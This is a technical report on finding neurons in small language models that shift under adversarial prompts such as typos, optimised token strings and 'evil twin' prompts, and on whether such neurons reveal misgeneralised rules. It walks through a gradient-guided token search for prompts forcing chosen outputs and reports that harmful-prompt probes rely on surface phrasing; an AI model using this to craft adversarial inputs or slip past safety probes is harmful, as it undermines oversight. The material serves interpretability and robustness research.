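# Neurons That Shift Under Adversarial Prompts in Small Language Models, and What They Say About Misgeneralisation

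## Neurons, small models and misgeneralisation

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, and anyone who has the model's weights can record them. Some researchers use these recordings to study failures. They run a model on an ordinary prompt and on an adversarial prompt, which someone has altered or searched for to produce an error or a chosen output. Then they rank the model's neurons, which are units inside its layers, by how much each one's activity differs between the two runs. They hope the top-ranked neurons mark a place where the model learned the wrong rule in training.

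Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, ran a simple version of this comparison. They gave dictionary definitions to Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with roughly 2 billion parameters, and had it name the word defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept 5,000 definitions that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 1.00. Then they inserted one random letter or digit into the token that mattered most to the answer, which could turn "swan" into "s5wan". Accuracy fell to 0.86. They also compared each neuron's average activity on misspelt and clean definitions, and found that the difference was far larger for a few neurons than for the rest.

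Some neurons respond to typos, but it is less clear that those neurons cause the wrong answers. Tsuji and colleagues concede that their method cannot separate neurons that help repair a typo from neurons that a typo damages. There is also no evidence so far about what rule the model learned in training. Inferring such a rule from the ranking requires a more exact definition of a neuron and of which failures count as misgeneralisation.

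### What a neuron is

All the language models discussed here are transformers. For each token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and as the channel through which layers communicate. In GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, each layer adds to the vector twice. Attention first moves information between tokens, so the vector for "swan" can include information from "young". The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

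Neurons sit in the middle of the feed-forward layer. The activation of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $x$ is the residual-stream vector after normalisation, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are weights and a bias that training has fixed for that neuron. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity. GPT-2 uses the GeLU, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) defines as $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, with $\Phi(z)$ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A weighted sum of 3 passes through almost unchanged, and a sum of −3 comes out very close to zero. The neuron then adds $a_i$ times a second fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream. So each neuron has a pattern that it matches and a push that it gives when the match is good.

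*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean an entry in the MLP's hidden state, and names each neuron by layer and index. For example, 11.584 is a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small, whose layers run from 0 to 11. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, study the same unit under the name "knowledge neuron". A neuron has one activation per token, so reporting a single shift for a neuron over a long prompt requires choosing some tokens or averaging over them.

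Other papers use "neuron" to mean a dimension of the residual stream. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, counts 768 "neurons" per layer in GPT-2, which is the width of the residual stream. Rotating the axes of the residual stream, and adjusting the weight matrices that read from it and write to it, would change every coordinate but leave the model's outputs the same, aside from some details of normalisation. There is therefore little reason to expect one coordinate to mean anything by itself. The axes defined by neurons can't be rotated in this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis and take it as a reason to expect individual neurons, more than individual residual-stream dimensions, to be meaningful.

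Not every neuron has a single, clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on French text, which they call monosemantic, and another that fires on six unrelated word sequences, which they call polysemantic. Their explanation is that text has more properties worth tracking than a layer has neurons, so the model packs several properties into shared neurons (superposition). They saw the strongest signs of this in the first quarter of the layers. Superposition makes it harder to interpret a ranking of neurons by their response to a typo. A tokeniser may split "youneg" into "you" and "neg", and a neuron whose activation jumps at "neg" could be responding to the misspelling, to the fragment as it occurs in "negative", or to some unrelated pattern that shares the neuron.

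Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained on the recorded activations of a finished model. It learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers call these directions features. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts an autoencoder with 24,576 features for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, or 32 for each dimension of the stream. Google's Gemma Scope project offers a suite of autoencoders for Gemma 2, and its page for *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* compares the tool to a microscope that breaks activations down into underlying concepts.

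"Feature" can also mean, in an older and looser sense, a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code", an example from Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Ideally each direction on the autoencoder's list would match one such property, but nothing guarantees it. A neuron is part of the model, while an autoencoder's feature also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. A shift in a neuron is not direct evidence of a shift in a feature, or the reverse.

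### Why researchers use small models

Here a small language model means one with up to about 3 billion parameters. A model's neuron count is its number of layers times the width of its feed-forward layer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to much larger models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions (*MARS-M*, 2025). GPT-2-type models have four neurons per layer for every residual-stream dimension, a ratio that *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) states for its own versions. GPT-2 small therefore has 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 in all.

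Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 9,216 neurons each, or 239,616 in total. A survey, *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), lists the width as 18,432, which is double because it includes both weight matrices that read the residual stream in a gated feed-forward layer. The layer applies an activation function to the output of one matrix, then multiplies the result, entry by entry, by the output of the other, so each pair of entries yields only one neuron. Researchers can record either the output of the activation function alone or the product. Tsuji and colleagues define a neuron by the output of the activation function. Their cut-off, the top 0.5% of neurons, comes to about 1,200 in this model.

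Small models have few enough neurons that a researcher can examine every one instead of guessing where to look. One run of GPT-2 small on a prompt gives the activations of all 36,864 neurons, and switching them off one at a time takes another 36,864 runs. Llama-3.1-70B has about 2.3 million neurons counted the same way, or 62 times as many, and each run takes several hundred times more compute if compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The same search would therefore take tens of thousands of times more compute.

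The small version needs no special equipment. TransformerLens, a free software library, lets users record any internal activation of an open model and replace it while the model runs, and its introductory example loads GPT-2 small on an ordinary processor. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for weak points in GPT-2 small on a laptop graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) ran Gemma 2 2B on a MacBook Pro. All of this requires open weights, so an outsider can't do it with a model that a company offers only through a chat window or a programming interface.

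*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) gives the larger reason for studying small models: the field is young, so researchers develop methods on them first and intend to apply those methods to bigger models later. The evidence that this will work is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues compared models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that some properties acquire a dedicated neuron only as models grow, while others split into finer ones or seem to come and go at random. Even small models are still poorly understood. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines only the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, interprets 27 of its neurons as a kind of switching program, and leaves about 3,040 unexplained.

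Small models also have fewer skills to lose. Tsuji and colleagues had to cut their test set from 5,000 definitions to 1,000 for the Llama 3 family because its smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, could not answer enough of them. One typo lowered the score of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to 0.86 and that of the 27-billion-parameter model to 0.95. This matters because misgeneralisation is by definition a failure in which the model remains competent.

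### What counts as misgeneralisation

A distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ systematically from those it was trained on. These new inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Many models perform badly on OOD inputs, and misgeneralisation is one way they do so.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated goal misgeneralisation with agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward in video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward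 on every training level, and the agent had learned to go right, which nobody intended. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent receive low reward in the new environment and that its behaviour be more probable, on average, under a mixture of policies that pursue some reward than under a mixture of policies that pursue none. The second condition rules out aimless behaviour but does not identify which reward the agent pursues. They acknowledge that heading for a tall, left-facing wall would explain the CoinRun behaviour about as well as heading right, and they needed further experiments to favour "go right". Anyone who claims to have found a wrongly learned rule inside a language model faces the same difficulty, with many more candidate rules.

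*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, defines the problem for learning systems in general. A system misgeneralises its goal when it competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert that already knew the order. It learned to follow its companion. When paired with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still followed closely and collected penalties. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent.

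The upside-down agent is an example of what *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralisation, in which a system acts incompetently on new inputs. A better understanding of its surroundings should help an agent that fails in this way, but it may only make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) keeps the distinction. It describes goal misgeneralisation in terms of a proxy goal that rewards the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in new environments, and shows that whether the problem can arise depends on the training objective.

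Ordinary error differs from both. When a model gets a correctly spelt, unremarkable definition wrong, there is no distribution shift, and the mistake shows only that the model never learned the word or learned it poorly. Tsuji and colleagues removed such cases by keeping only definitions that the model could answer.

These ideas are harder to apply to text than to games. A game has a known reward, so researchers can say what the agent should have pursued. Langosco and colleagues warn that goal failures and capability failures are hard to distinguish in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples of correct output, as a language model does when it learns to predict the next token. They point to an old dispute about whether adversarial examples exploit a malfunction or a pattern that really did predict the right answer in the training data. On the second view, the model's wrong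 answer is a competent use of an unintended rule. For language models it therefore seems safer to speak of rules than of goals. Shah and colleagues do describe a language-model case, in which Gopher had seen worked examples of asking for the values of unknown letters and then asked "What's 6?" when a sum contained no unknowns. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, about a hundred times the upper limit for a small model in this report.

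### Three claims about a top-ranked neuron

It is easy to slide from one of these claims to the next:

1. The neuron responds to the alteration in the prompt.
2. The neuron causes the changed output.
3. The neuron reveals a rule that the model learned wrongly.

A ranking by activation shift supports only the claim that neurons respond to a prompt, and that response can be trivial. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) added polite words, insults or random words to questions for Gemma 2 2B and looked at which sparse-autoencoder features became active. The features mostly matched the added words, such as "please" and "kindly" in the polite prompts and "banana" and "quantum" in the random ones. Often the same features became active whatever the question was.

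To show that a neuron causes the changed output, researchers have to intervene on it. In ablation, they replace its activation with zero or an average value. In activation patching, they copy its activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and see whether the answer changes to match. But a neuron can pass either test and still have nothing to do with a wrong rule. If the model needs a neuron to recognise nouns, for example, disturbing it will spoil answers to both misspelt and clean definitions, which is breakdown rather than misgeneralisation.

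The claim that the model follows a wrong rule needs the most evidence. Researchers would have to state the rule, show that it fitted the training data, and find inputs on which it and the intended rule give different answers. They would then have to show that the model's answers on those inputs follow the wrong rule, and that the neuron in question helps produce them. If Gemma 2 2B ignored the damaged word in "a young s5wan" and named the young of some other animal, and did the same for hundreds of other definitions, that would begin to look like a rule. An accuracy of 0.86 is equally compatible with wrong answers that follow no pattern.

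## What counts as an adversarial prompt

García-Carrasco and colleagues give the usual definition of an adversarial example. Take an input $x$ for which a model $f$ gives the correct answer $y$. Another input $x'$ is adversarial if it is very close to $x$ but the model gets it wrong:

$$\rho(x, x') < \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \neq y,$$

where $\rho$ measures the distance between the inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small number.

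Adversarial examples are easier to define for photographs than for text, because a tiny change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same and the correct label unchanged. Any edit to text replaces, adds or removes whole tokens, and one new word may change the correct answer. So researchers have to hold something else fixed, such as the meaning, the correct answer or the model's output, and their choice affects what they can infer from a shift in a neuron. Some also search for prompts that produce a chosen output, and this report calls those prompts adversarial even if the output is correct.

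### What each alteration holds fixed

A typing error does not change the intended meaning or the correct answer. Tsuji and colleagues added typos to up to 16 tokens per definition. They chose the tokens using gradients, which measure how strongly each token affects the probability of the right answer. Some neurons may respond to the way a typo splits a word into extra tokens rather than to the error itself.

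Paraphrases also keep the meaning and the correct answer, but change the wording. Kervadec and colleagues used sets of near-paraphrased templates, such as "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is a place and the model supplies Y. These paraphrases aren't attacks, but they show how much a model's activations vary when people ask for the same fact in different ways.

In a minimal pair, the two prompts differ in one word that matters to the task. For example, GPT-2 small can complete "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O", but if "Manager" replaces "Officer", the correct letter is "M". García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the third word to find the parts of the model that handle that word. The correct answer changes with the prompt, so the model's output should change too.

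They then searched a fixed list of nouns for third words that make GPT-2 small fail, and collected 1,000 failures. The task and the sentence frame stay the same, but this selection changes the mix of words. Third words beginning with A were about six times more likely to appear among the failures than in the original data, and those beginning with S about three times more likely. If someone ranked neurons by how much their activation differed between the failures and ordinary acronyms, a neuron that fires on any word beginning with A would score highly, even if it fired just as strongly when the model got such words right.

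Optimised prompts hold only the model's output fixed and put no constraint on wording.

### How a token search works

The method grew out of research on adversarial attacks against text classifiers. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to measure what language models know. In one test, RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters, sorted film reviews into positive and negative by filling in a blank after each one. Accuracy was 85.2% with the words "this movie was" between the review and the blank, and 91.4% with the words the algorithm found, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

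Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a later version of the algorithm on models that continue a text, including Pythia-1.4B. Their targets were harmless continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. One was "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London." The search goes as follows:

1. Start with any prompt of a fixed length, in this case ten tokens.
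2. Run the model and compute the loss, $-\log P(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt})$. The loss falls as the target becomes more probable.
3. At each position in the prompt, estimate how the loss would change if each other token in the vocabulary took that place. Shortlist the 256 most promising tokens per position.
4. Draw 256 candidate prompts from these shortlists, each with one token replaced. Run the model on all of them and keep the one with the lowest loss.
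5. Repeat up to 50 times. The search succeeds if the model then produces exactly the target when it always picks its most probable next token.

The estimate in step 3 makes the search affordable. A model represents each token in its vocabulary by a vector, called an embedding. The gradient gives the direction in which to move the current token's embedding so that the target becomes more probable as quickly as possible. Shin and colleagues score each replacement token $w$ by

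$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot \nabla \log P(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt}),$$

where $w_{\text{in}}$ is its embedding. The score is high if the embedding lies far along the right direction. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way costs about as much as running the model once forwards and once backwards. But a gradient describes very small movements, and replacing a token is a jump, so the estimate can be wrong. That is why step 4 runs the model on real candidates, which comes to as many as 12,800 runs for one prompt.

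For the Tower of London target, the search produced the prompt "throne wereiveredceryassociated pursuing Somerset where", after Rakotonirina and colleagues removed the tokens that made no difference. The loss doesn't reward grammar, so the prompt is gibberish. Still, "throne" and "Somerset" are plainly related to the target, and "where" leads naturally into "he was arrested". Other tokens seem to be filler that many unrelated tokens could replace without changing the continuation.

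### Evil twins

That search aims at a single continuation. A readable prompt has many possible continuations, though, and Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that match a readable one across all of them. They measure the difference between a readable prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big].$$

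Here $d$ is a continuation the model generates from $p^*$. The expression in brackets measures how much less probable that continuation is after $p$ than after $p^*$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the continuations of $p^*$. Averaging over every possible continuation is infeasible, so Melamed and colleagues estimated the average from 100 samples. The first term does not depend on $p$, so minimising the divergence means finding the prompt that makes the 100 samples most probable. The same token-swapping search can do this.

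A divergence of zero means that the model gives every continuation the same probability after either prompt, which is a much stronger condition than giving the same most likely answer. An estimate from 100 samples, however, could be zero even when the true divergence is slightly higher. The model's neurons may also behave differently on the two prompts when the true divergence is zero, because it measures only differences in outputs.

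Small values also need careful interpretation, because the average is taken over the readable prompt's continuations. If a twin behaves just like the original nine times out of ten and otherwise produces text that the original never would, its divergence is $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.1, which looks like a nearly perfect match.

The published twins are further away than that. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. If the logarithms are natural, a typical answer is about 40 times less probable after the twin than after the original. Over an answer of 100 tokens, that is a drop of less than 4% per token. When Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the sampled answers and asked it to guess the prompt, it proposed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. The guess is good English, but it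 leaves out the request for exactly two ways. Prompts that look like paraphrases to a person can still produce quite different distributions of answers.

The soil example comes from Vicuna-7B, which is too big to count as small here. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, applied the method to 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and to a tiny model that they trained on children's stories. They stopped each search once the divergence fell to 5.0 and discarded twins above 10.0. Of 1,200 prompts per open model, 1,156 remained for Gemma 2 2B but only 532 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The remaining pairs therefore have similar but not identical outputs, and for some models they over-represent prompts that are easy to imitate.

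### Adversarial does not mean harmful

A garbled question about soil is harmless but still adversarial in the sense used here. People can also make harmful requests in plain, correctly spelt English without trying to trick the model. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones is therefore the wrong way to look for "attack neurons". The two sets differ in topic and often in phrasing, and a neuron that separates them may be responding to either.

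In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate malicious from benign prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, usually scoring above 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with innocent content and kept the sentence structure. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts correctly and misclassified the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the same innocent content, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%.

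The probes had evidently learned to rely on phrasing. In their training data, a certain style of instruction had always accompanied harmful content, just as the coin in CoinRun had always been at the right-hand end. Wang and colleagues studied residual-stream activations in models with at least 4 billion parameters, but a ranking of neurons based on the same two sets of prompts would have the same problem.

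More recent evidence is less one-sided. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes on XSTest, a dataset whose safe and unsafe prompts both contain alarming words. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks an unsafe prompt above a safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best classifier that saw only the text scored 0.728, while the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. The activations therefore carried information that simple word counts did not. On another dataset, OR-Bench, the probes' advantage shrank, and they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded dangerous. Probes seem able to pick up more than vocabulary, but they can still confuse apparent harm with real harm.

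Neither result is about attacks. To find neurons that respond to an attack, researchers would have to compare altered and unaltered versions of the same requests, to keep the topic constant.

### Control prompts

Any two prompts will produce different activations, so the size of a shift means little by itself. The obvious baseline is the difference between two natural prompts. Kervadec and colleagues compared human-written prompts with each other, machine-made prompts with each other, and the two types with each other. Separately, they measured how often two prompts led to the same answer, as well as perplexity, which is higher the more surprising a text is to the model. In OPT-1.3b, a model from Meta, average perplexity was about 400 for human prompts and 30,300 for machine-made prompts built from real tokens. With a gap that large, a neuron might respond to the strangeness of the text,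 regardless of the text's effect on the model.

Random strings of tokens help to test whether a neuron responds to a prompt's optimisation or only to its strangeness, because they are strange but not optimised. Melamed and colleagues (2025) could tell optimised from natural prompts using a few activations. Their baselines compared natural prompts with other natural prompts and with random ones. Comparing optimised prompts directly with random ones would be more informative here. If a neuron responds equally to both, its response probably has nothing to do with the optimisation.

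Even random strings need to resemble the optimised prompts in some respects, including how rare their tokens are. Melamed and colleagues checked how often each token appears in the training data of Pythia-1.4B and of their children's-story model, and found that most tokens in optimised prompts are rarer than those in natural prompts. They suggest that the models have had little training on such tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal to follow. A neuron that fires on rare tokens of any kind, such as obscure surnames, would fire more on optimised prompts and rise to the top of a ranking, so a researcher could easily mislabel it an adversarial neuron. Testing it on natural sentences full of rare words, or on random strings with the same token frequencies as the optimised prompts, would expose the error, because it would fire more on those too.

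A strongly influential last token also doesn't show that a prompt is adversarial, because natural prompts often have one too. Melamed and colleagues scored each token's influence by deleting it and measuring the KL divergence between the prompt with it and the prompt without it. In the models without instruction training, the most influential token was usually punctuation, typically at the end. In the story sentence "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed.", the full stop scored 17.82, and the next most influential token, "Bob", scored 1.07. In the sentence's optimised counterpart, the final exclamation mark scored 14.04. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that they could almost never remove or replace the last token in either kind of prompt without ruining the continuation.

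Researchers often record activations at the last token, as Melamed and colleagues did for their classifiers, so a difference in final tokens can confound the comparison. In one of their Pythia-1.4B examples, the natural prompt ends in a full stop and its optimised twin ends in the single token "?).". A neuron that detects closing brackets would separate that pair. If many twins end in similar tokens, the neuron could be mistaken for a general detector of optimised prompts. Giving both prompts the same final token avoids this problem, for instance by letting the search change every token except the last.

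Prompts also need to be matched for length, because length affects a token's position and any average over the prompt. The natural prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues used for Pythia-1.4B averaged 38.6 tokens, compared with ten for the optimised ones. Typos can also split a word into more tokens, so Tsuji and colleagues made "split" prompts for comparison. If a typo turned "young" into two tokens, they also gave the model the correctly spelt word as "y" and "oung".

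Shuffling an optimised prompt while keeping its last token in place would produce a control with the same length, token rarity and final token. Rakotonirina and colleagues did this to see whether order matters. They compared the continuations of the shuffled and original prompts using BLEU, a measure of word overlap that reaches 1 for identical texts, and the average for Pythia-1.4B was 0.05. The shuffled prompts contain the same tokens but have almost entirely lost the effect, so a neuron that responds alike to both versions is probably responding to the tokens themselves rather than their order.

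### Separating a changed prompt from a changed output

Even with these controls on the prompt, a ranking can mix up the prompt's form with the model's failure. If every clean prompt in a study gets the right answer and every altered prompt gets a wrong one, a neuron that differs between them may respond to the alteration, the error or both. Separating these effects takes four groups of prompts, which the table illustrates with the word-definition task. An output counts as changed if it differs from the correct answer.

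| | Output unchanged | Output changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt not altered | "a young swan" gives "cygnet" | a clean definition that the model gets wrong |
| Prompt altered | "a young s5wan" still gives "cygnet" | "a young s5wan" gives some other word |

Researchers can isolate sensitivity to form by comparing clean and altered prompts that both lead to the right answer. The output is the same, so a consistent difference in a neuron's activation must come from the change in the text. They can isolate failure by comparing altered prompts that still lead to the right answer with altered prompts that don't. Every prompt in this comparison contains a typo, so a neuron that only detects typos should respond similarly to both groups.

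Clean definitions that the model gets wrong are a further check. A neuron that is more active both during these errors and when a typo causes one may reflect uncertainty or a hard question and have no special connection with typos. Tsuji and colleagues excluded definitions that the model got wrong without typos from the start. They did compare the two altered groups, using 100 definitions that Gemma 2 models still answered correctly after one typo and 100 that they did not.

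That comparison comes close to isolating failure, but its groups depend on which definitions the model got right. The definitions it got wrong may have been harder to begin with, or the typo may have destroyed a more important word. A better version would put several typos into the same definition, one at a time, and compare those that broke the answer with those that didn't. Each definition would then act as its own control, although the tokeniser might still split "s5wan" and "swxan" differently.

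Evil twins count as altered prompts with unchanged output if the researcher sets a limit on how much divergence can be treated as unchanged. They have no ready-made counterparts with changed output, because Melamed and colleagues discarded the searches that ended too far from the original. Those failed searches would be worth keeping for this comparison, and shuffled twins could also serve. For acronyms, the cases with unchanged output are missing. García-Carrasco and colleagues collected third words that GPT-2 small gets wrong, but the comparison also needs words with the same first letter that the model gets right.

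## Measuring and ranking activation shifts

Suppose a researcher has 100 dictionary definitions and the same 100 definitions with typos. To find the neurons that respond to the typos, the researcher can:

1. Run the model on every prompt in both sets and record every neuron's activation at every token.
2. Reduce each neuron's activations on a prompt to one number, for example by keeping only the last token or by averaging over all tokens.
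3. Score each neuron by how much that number differs between the two sets.
4. Rank the neurons by score and keep the top $k$.
5. Score the same $k$ neurons again on prompts that played no part in the ranking.

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) followed the first four steps for models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token, calculated the difference between its averages on two sets of prompts, and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences in either direction. In Gemma 2 2B, that cut-off would keep 240 neurons. The method requires no training, and some of their searches used only eight prompts per set, but the choices made at each step can change which neurons rank highest.

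### Choosing tokens and pairing prompts

In a model that predicts the next token, each token's vector can take in information only from the tokens before it, so neurons can respond to the whole prompt only at the last token. Melamed and colleagues also used the last token, but they took the output of each layer, so their units are residual-stream dimensions.

Recording only the last token can miss a neuron that fires at the typo. In "a s5wan that is still young", such a neuron might fire at "5" and be inactive again by "young". Averaging over the prompt would include that activation, but a single activation of 10 in a ten-token prompt gives the same average as an activation of 1 at every token. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averages over French text can't distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs. Taking the maximum preserves a short burst, but longer prompts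 have more chances to produce a high value.

If each altered prompt has its own original, the researcher can subtract the neuron's activation on the original from its activation on the altered prompt. The average shift stays the same, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, but pairing can remove a lot of noise. Suppose a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 8 across 100 definitions, and a typo adds close to 4 every time. Without pairing, the original and altered activations overlap heavily. Subtracting within pairs cancels the variation between definitions and leaves 100 rises of about 4.

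Typos and evil twins provide such pairs, while sets of harmful and harmless requests usually don't. Pairing also requires matching token positions. If a typo splits a word into two tokens, every later token shifts by one position, so the fifth tokens of the two prompts may come from different words.

### Three neurons and the mean difference

The choice of score matters just as much. Here are three invented neurons:

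| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean on natural prompts | 40 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean on altered prompts | 44 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 8 in both sets | 0.2 in both sets | 0 on natural, 3 on altered |
| Output gradient | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 |

Neuron C's activation is always 0 on natural prompts. It reaches 10 on one altered prompt in ten and stays at 0 on the others, so its average on altered prompts is 1.0. The output gradient is how much a chosen output of the model changes when the neuron's activation rises by one unit.

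The mean difference for neuron $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_i(p'_j) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_i(p_j),$$

where $p_j$ are the $N$ natural prompts and $p'_j$ the $M$ altered ones. Researchers usually rank neurons by its absolute value, so that a neuron that goes quiet counts as much as one that becomes active. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call this method Probeless, because it needs no trained classifier.

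Neuron A scores 44 − 40 = 4, neuron C scores 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 and neuron B scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the order is A, C, B. But A's activation has risen by only 10%, which is less than it varies from prompt to prompt. Ranking by mean difference tends to put neurons with large activations first, even when the change is small for that neuron.

### Scores that allow for a neuron's usual range

Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for this:

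$$d_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{s_{i,\text{natural}}^2 + s_{i,\text{altered}}^2}{2}}.$$

Neuron A now scores 4 / 8 = 0.5, and neuron B scores 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For neuron C, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0 + 9)/2} \approx 2.12$, which gives 1.0 / 2.12 = 0.47. The order becomes B, A, C.

That order depends on which standard deviation the researcher uses. Neuron C never varies on natural prompts, so dividing by the natural standard deviation alone would give it an infinite score and move it from last place to first. Nearly constant neurons can also score too high. A shift of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0001 scores 10, well above neuron B, although a shift that small may have no effect on the model. Requiring a minimum shift as well as a high score would exclude such neurons.

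AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the problem by using only the order of the activations. It is the chance that a random altered prompt activates the neuron more than a random natural one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}_i = P\big(a_i(p') > a_i(p)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(a_i(p') = a_i(p)\big).$$

A neuron that does not respond to the alteration scores about 0.5, and one whose activation is always higher on altered prompts scores 1. Neurons whose activation falls score below 0.5, so a ranking should use the distance from 0.5. If the activations of neurons A and B follow bell curves, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.998. Neuron C's activation is higher on the altered prompt in one comparison in ten, and the other nine are ties at zero. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55.

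A few enormous activations can't dominate an AUROC, but the score also doesn't reflect how large they are. Neuron C would still score 0.55 if it reached 10,000 instead of 10. A neuron that responds strongly to only one kind of typo will score badly, even if it explains most of the failures on that kind.

### Overlap scores

Another approach is to set a threshold and count a neuron as either active or inactive. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, describe a score of this kind called intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well a neuron's active periods match some property of the text. With "this prompt is altered" as the property, the score is

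$$\text{IoU}_i = \frac{\text{number of prompts that are altered and activate neuron } i}{\text{number of prompts that are altered or activate neuron } i}.$$

With 100 prompts of each kind and a threshold of 0.6, neuron B exceeds the threshold on about 98 altered prompts and 2 natural ones, so it scores 98/102 = 0.96. Neuron C exceeds it on 10 altered prompts and scores 10/100 = 0.10. Neuron A exceeds it on all 200 prompts and scores 100/200 = 0.50, even though exceeding the threshold does not distinguish altered prompts from natural ones. Setting a separate threshold for each neuron would reduce that problem.

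The same ratio can compare two prompts if the number of neurons active on both is divided by the number active on either. This single number can show that a model processes the two prompts differently, but not which neurons matter most. A neuron that barely crosses the threshold counts as much as one whose activation jumps by 100.

### Weights in a sparse probe

All these scores treat each neuron separately. A probe reads many neurons at once and learns how much weight to give each of them. To find a small set of useful neurons, researchers can train it to minimise

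$$-\sum_j \log P_\theta(c_j \mid a(p_j)) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|,$$

where the sum over $j$ covers both sets of prompts, $c_j$ is the correct label (natural or altered), $a(p_j)$ is the list of all activations on the prompt and $\theta_i$ is the weight on neuron $i$. The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises weights, and it reduces most of them to exactly zero if $\lambda$ is large enough. The score of neuron $i$ is $|\theta_i|$.

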